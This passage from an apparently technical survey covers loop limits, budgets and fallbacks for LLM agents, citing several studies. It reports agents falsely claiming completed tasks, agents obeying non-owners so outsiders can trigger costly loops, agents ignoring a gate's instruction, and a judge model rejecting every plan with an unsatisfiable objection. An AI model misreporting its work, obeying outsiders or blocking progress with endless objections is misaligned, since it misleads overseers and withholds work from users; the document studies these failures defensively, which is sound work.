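### Detecting a lack of progress

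A cap stops a loop eventually, but a check for progress can stop it sooner. VReAct stores the result of each action. If the agent repeats an action, it gets the stored result and a warning instead of making a new tool call.

This rule suits a fixed set of documents but not a live system. During an outage, a second reading of processor use five minutes later is new evidence, and a stored result would hide any change. For measurements that can change, the rule should allow a repeat after a set interval.

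Judges can also block progress by raising an objection that no revision can satisfy. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, a model rejected all five plans it reviewed, typically because the plan did not guarantee that two things would turn out to be the same. No plan can guarantee that before the search has run. In one case, the model raised the same objection after both attempts to write a new plan.

GSAR could detect this by comparing verdicts. If a rewrite leaves the same claims unsupported or contradicted, another rewrite is unlikely to help, and the system should replan. If a new investigation adds no evidence and leaves the same gaps, the system should stop. The comparison should use the judge's labels and the tool results, since a writer can easily change the wording without fixing anything.

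Kamelhar mentions "degenerate replan loops" in practice. To keep the planner from repeating the old plan, the paper recommends giving it the judge's reason for abstaining. It calls this the most effective remedy observed but gives no figures.

### Loops that outsiders can trigger

An attacker may be able to make an agent loop without changing its code. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send ordinary input, such as a request, document, link or support ticket. Such input can affect what the model writes, which tools it calls and which errors it encounters, and any of these may control whether the loop continues. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* often followed instructions from people other than their owners, which makes such an attack easier. An agent can also loop by accident, for example when a damaged file causes the same error on every attempt.

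A cap on retries does not fully control spending, because later rounds can cost much more than earlier ones. If each round adds 1,000 tokens to the message history and the system sends the whole history every time, ten rounds use 55,000 input tokens and a hundred use about five million. Each report therefore also needs limits on total tokens or money, elapsed time, and the size of the history.

Separate limits for each user and for the whole service stop an attacker from spreading the work over many requests. They also cover agents that start on a schedule. The software in *Agents of Chaos* wakes each agent every 30 minutes by default, so a limit on a single run would still let each agent use 48 full budgets a day.

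The program has to check these limits before each resource-intensive step and keep enough in reserve to return a result. When time runs out, it must also stop any background processes the agent has started, or they will keep running after the report is finished.

### Who bears the error when the budget is spent

If the loop ends without an accepted output, the system still has to return something. The options differ mainly in who has to deal with any remaining error.

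| Option | What the recipient gets | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|
| Release with a warning | The latest report, marked as degraded | The reader, who has to find the fault |
| Release the next proposal unchecked | An ordinary-looking output or action | The recipient, who does not know that earlier versions failed |
| Keep the best-scoring version | The version the judge rated highest | The reader, especially where the judge is wrong |
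| Report failure | The failed check and the confirmed evidence | The reader, who has to finish the work |
| Abstain | No answer | The person who asked, who also loses some correct answers |
| Pass to a person | A reviewed output, after a delay | The reviewer, and the reader if the reviewer misses the error |

GSAR releases the report with a warning banner, and Kamelhar argues that silently suppressing the report would be worse. Releasing it is reasonable when an engineer will read it, because the two confirmed measurements in the outage example are useful even if the reported cause is wrong. But the engineer can't tell from a general banner which claims to distrust. The judge has already sorted the claims, so the system could mark the unsupported and contradicted ones individually.

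A repair program may ignore a banner. GSAR returns the degraded flag separately from the report, so a program that reads only the report would treat that report as accepted. For automatic repairs, the system should return a failure that the program cannot process as a report.

Returning the best-scoring version avoids releasing a last attempt that made things worse, and VRR-Guard's required margin protects against small random differences in score. Without a margin, choosing the highest score also favours versions the judge overrated. If six versions are equally good and the judge's scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score will average about 0.06 above the typical one. The best-scoring version should therefore still carry a warning, and its higher score is no reason to relax the threshold.

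### Releasing the next proposal unchecked

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a decision gate that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. In customer service, for example, it checks tool calls that book or cancel a flight. Code checks facts such as dates and amounts, while a small model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change. If the gate rejects an action, the agent receives the reasons and can revise the action.

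The agent gets two revisions for an action that changes a record, and one for handing the customer over to a person or giving up. The gate then lets the next proposal through unchecked, so it cannot block the agent forever. But an agent that proposes the same wrong cancellation three times will carry it out, and the customer will have to deal with the error. After the second objection, the gate instructs the agent to reply to the customer instead of calling the tool again, but the agent can ignore this instruction.

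The paper compared agents with and without the gate by running every task three times. The table gives averages over the models in each test.

| Test | Models | Solved in all three runs, no gate | Solved in all three runs, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone troubleshooting | 8 | 39.2% | 56.0% |
| Airline bookings | 6 | 56.7% | 59.7% |
| General tool calling (BFCL) | 9 | 38.3% | 41.5% |

All eight models improved on troubleshooting, where agents often gave up too early. On airline bookings, four models improved and two got worse. The troubleshooting gains depended on which model played the customer. The main tests used GPT-4.1 in that role. With gpt-oss-120b instead, the success rate fell by 1.8 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

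Part of the benefit may come from just asking the agent to reconsider. When gpt-oss-120b was the agent on airline tasks, asking it to recheck every change raised the share of tasks it completed in all three runs from 32% to 42%, as much as the full gate did. Rechecking barely helped GPT-4.1, which did benefit from the gate's objections.

The gate also misses some incorrect changes even when it has revisions left. Of 101 incorrect changes in a labelled sample, 42 broke none of the rules it checks, because those rules cover company policy but not everything the customer asked for.

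These success rates combine tasks in which the gate never rejected a proposal with tasks in which the revisions ran out, so they do not show whether releasing the last proposal is better than blocking it. Testing that would require running both versions with the same number of revisions and counting wrong actions as well as completed tasks. Until then, releasing an unchecked proposal is defensible only for actions that are easy to reverse.

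### Abstaining under a hard limit

A system that runs out of budget can also withhold its answer. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, studied this on mathematics problems with a strict limit on the tokens a model could generate. The model was often still reasoning when it reached the limit. Forcing it to answer shortly before the limit produced many more correct answers, but also many more wrong ones.

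The Tail-CRC method first trains the model to finish within the limit, with a reward for correct answers and no extra penalty for wrong ones. It then scores each answer by how improbable its tokens were under the model, averaged over the least probable tenth. The system submits the answer only if this average is below a cutoff.

The cutoff comes from a labelled sample, as in conformal risk control. With a sample of 300 problems and a target of 6.5%, the cutoff may let through at most 18 wrong answers. This keeps the expected share of problems that receive a wrong answer within the target, as long as new problems resemble the sample.

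The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. DAPO and Omni-MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and Omni-MATH is harder.

| Policy | DAPO, correct | DAPO, wrong | Omni-MATH, correct | Omni-MATH, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit only answers finished unaided | 35.4% | 0.8% | 17.7% | 5.0% |
| Force an answer before the limit | 53.2% | 14.6% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Train the model, submit everything | 57.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% | 41.8% |
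| Train the model, abstain above the cutoff | 39.1% | 5.9% | 18.0% | 6.5% |

Abstaining cut wrong answers on Omni-MATH from 41.8% of problems to 6.5%, but it also withheld more than half of the correct answers. The error target applies to all problems, including those left unanswered, so the error rate among submitted answers was higher than 6.5%, at about 27%.

The first row is a strong competitor. On DAPO, 98% of the answers the untrained model finished unaided were correct. Forcing it to answer when it ran out of budget added 17.8 percentage points of correct answers and 13.8 points of wrong ones. These extra answers were much less reliable, so running out of budget was a useful warning sign. On Omni-MATH, submitting only finished answers gave almost as many correct results as Tail-CRC and slightly fewer wrong ones.

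With half the token limit, the untrained model rarely finished and correctly answered only 7.6% of DAPO problems. Tail-CRC answered 33.9% correctly and 7.1% incorrectly. A calibrated decision to abstain is therefore most useful when the budget is too small for most tasks to finish unaided.

Chen and Li also trained a version with a penalty for wrong answers. On DAPO with the smaller limit, wrong answers fell from 18.9% to 10.2%, but correct ones fell from 41.4% to 29.4%, and the model ran out of tokens much more often.

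These were small models solving problems with definite answers, and they used no tools. An outage report can contain several confirmed facts even when the cause is unknown, so withholding the whole report would waste evidence. Reporting failure as VReAct does would be more useful. The system could state that it has no verified cause, list the processor and request readings, and note that nobody has examined the background jobs.

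### Passing the case to a person

Human review is often the last resort, but its capacity is limited, and the retry budget largely determines how many cases reach it. Take the earlier example of fresh attempts, with p = 0.4, v = 0.9 and f = 0.2. Suppose the system handles 200 reports a day and a reviewer can deal with 12.

| Attempts allowed | Cases for review per day | Reviewers needed | Wrong reports released without review |
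|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 9 | 24 |
| 2 | 54 | 5 | 36 |
| 3 | 28 | 3 | 43 |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 48 |

Allowing more attempts reduces the reviewers' workload but doubles the number of wrong reports that nobody reviews. A short queue is therefore not evidence that the system is working well. Reviewers should spend some of their time on a random sample of accepted reports, because they cannot find false acceptances by reviewing only rejected ones.

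Agents can also add to the queue by giving up too soon. This was the main failure in the troubleshooting tests of *Think Before You Act*, where the gate sent agents back to finish any required steps. That check is hard to get right. For airline bookings, the researchers switched it off because it flagged 26% of handovers in tasks the agent had otherwise solved.

The program should send a case to a person when the budget runs out, whether or not the agent asks for help. *Agents of Chaos* concludes that its agents could carry out subtasks but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence.

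Reviewers also miss errors. In one benchmark, the number of marked errors rose tenfold after a second round of annotation. This suggests that a single reading can miss many errors, although the annotators may have applied a stricter standard the second time.

Review is also worthwhile less often when the reviewer misses errors. In the earlier example, an output should go to a perfect reviewer if its chance of being wrong is above 10%. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, that threshold rises to 20%.

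Neither Kamelhar's tests nor those of *Think Before You Act* included human reviewers, so a team has to measure how well its own reviewers perform. It can mix old reports with known faults into the queue and record how many of the faults reviewers find and how long they take. The reviewers should see the tool results as well as the text. In several cases in *Agents of Chaos*, agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed they had not, and someone who read only the report would have had no reason to doubt it.

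The queue needs a deadline too. Outages tend to produce many reports at once, just when engineers have the least time to review them. If nobody responds in time, the system can send an engineer the report with its doubtful claims marked, but it should block any automatic repair until someone approves it.
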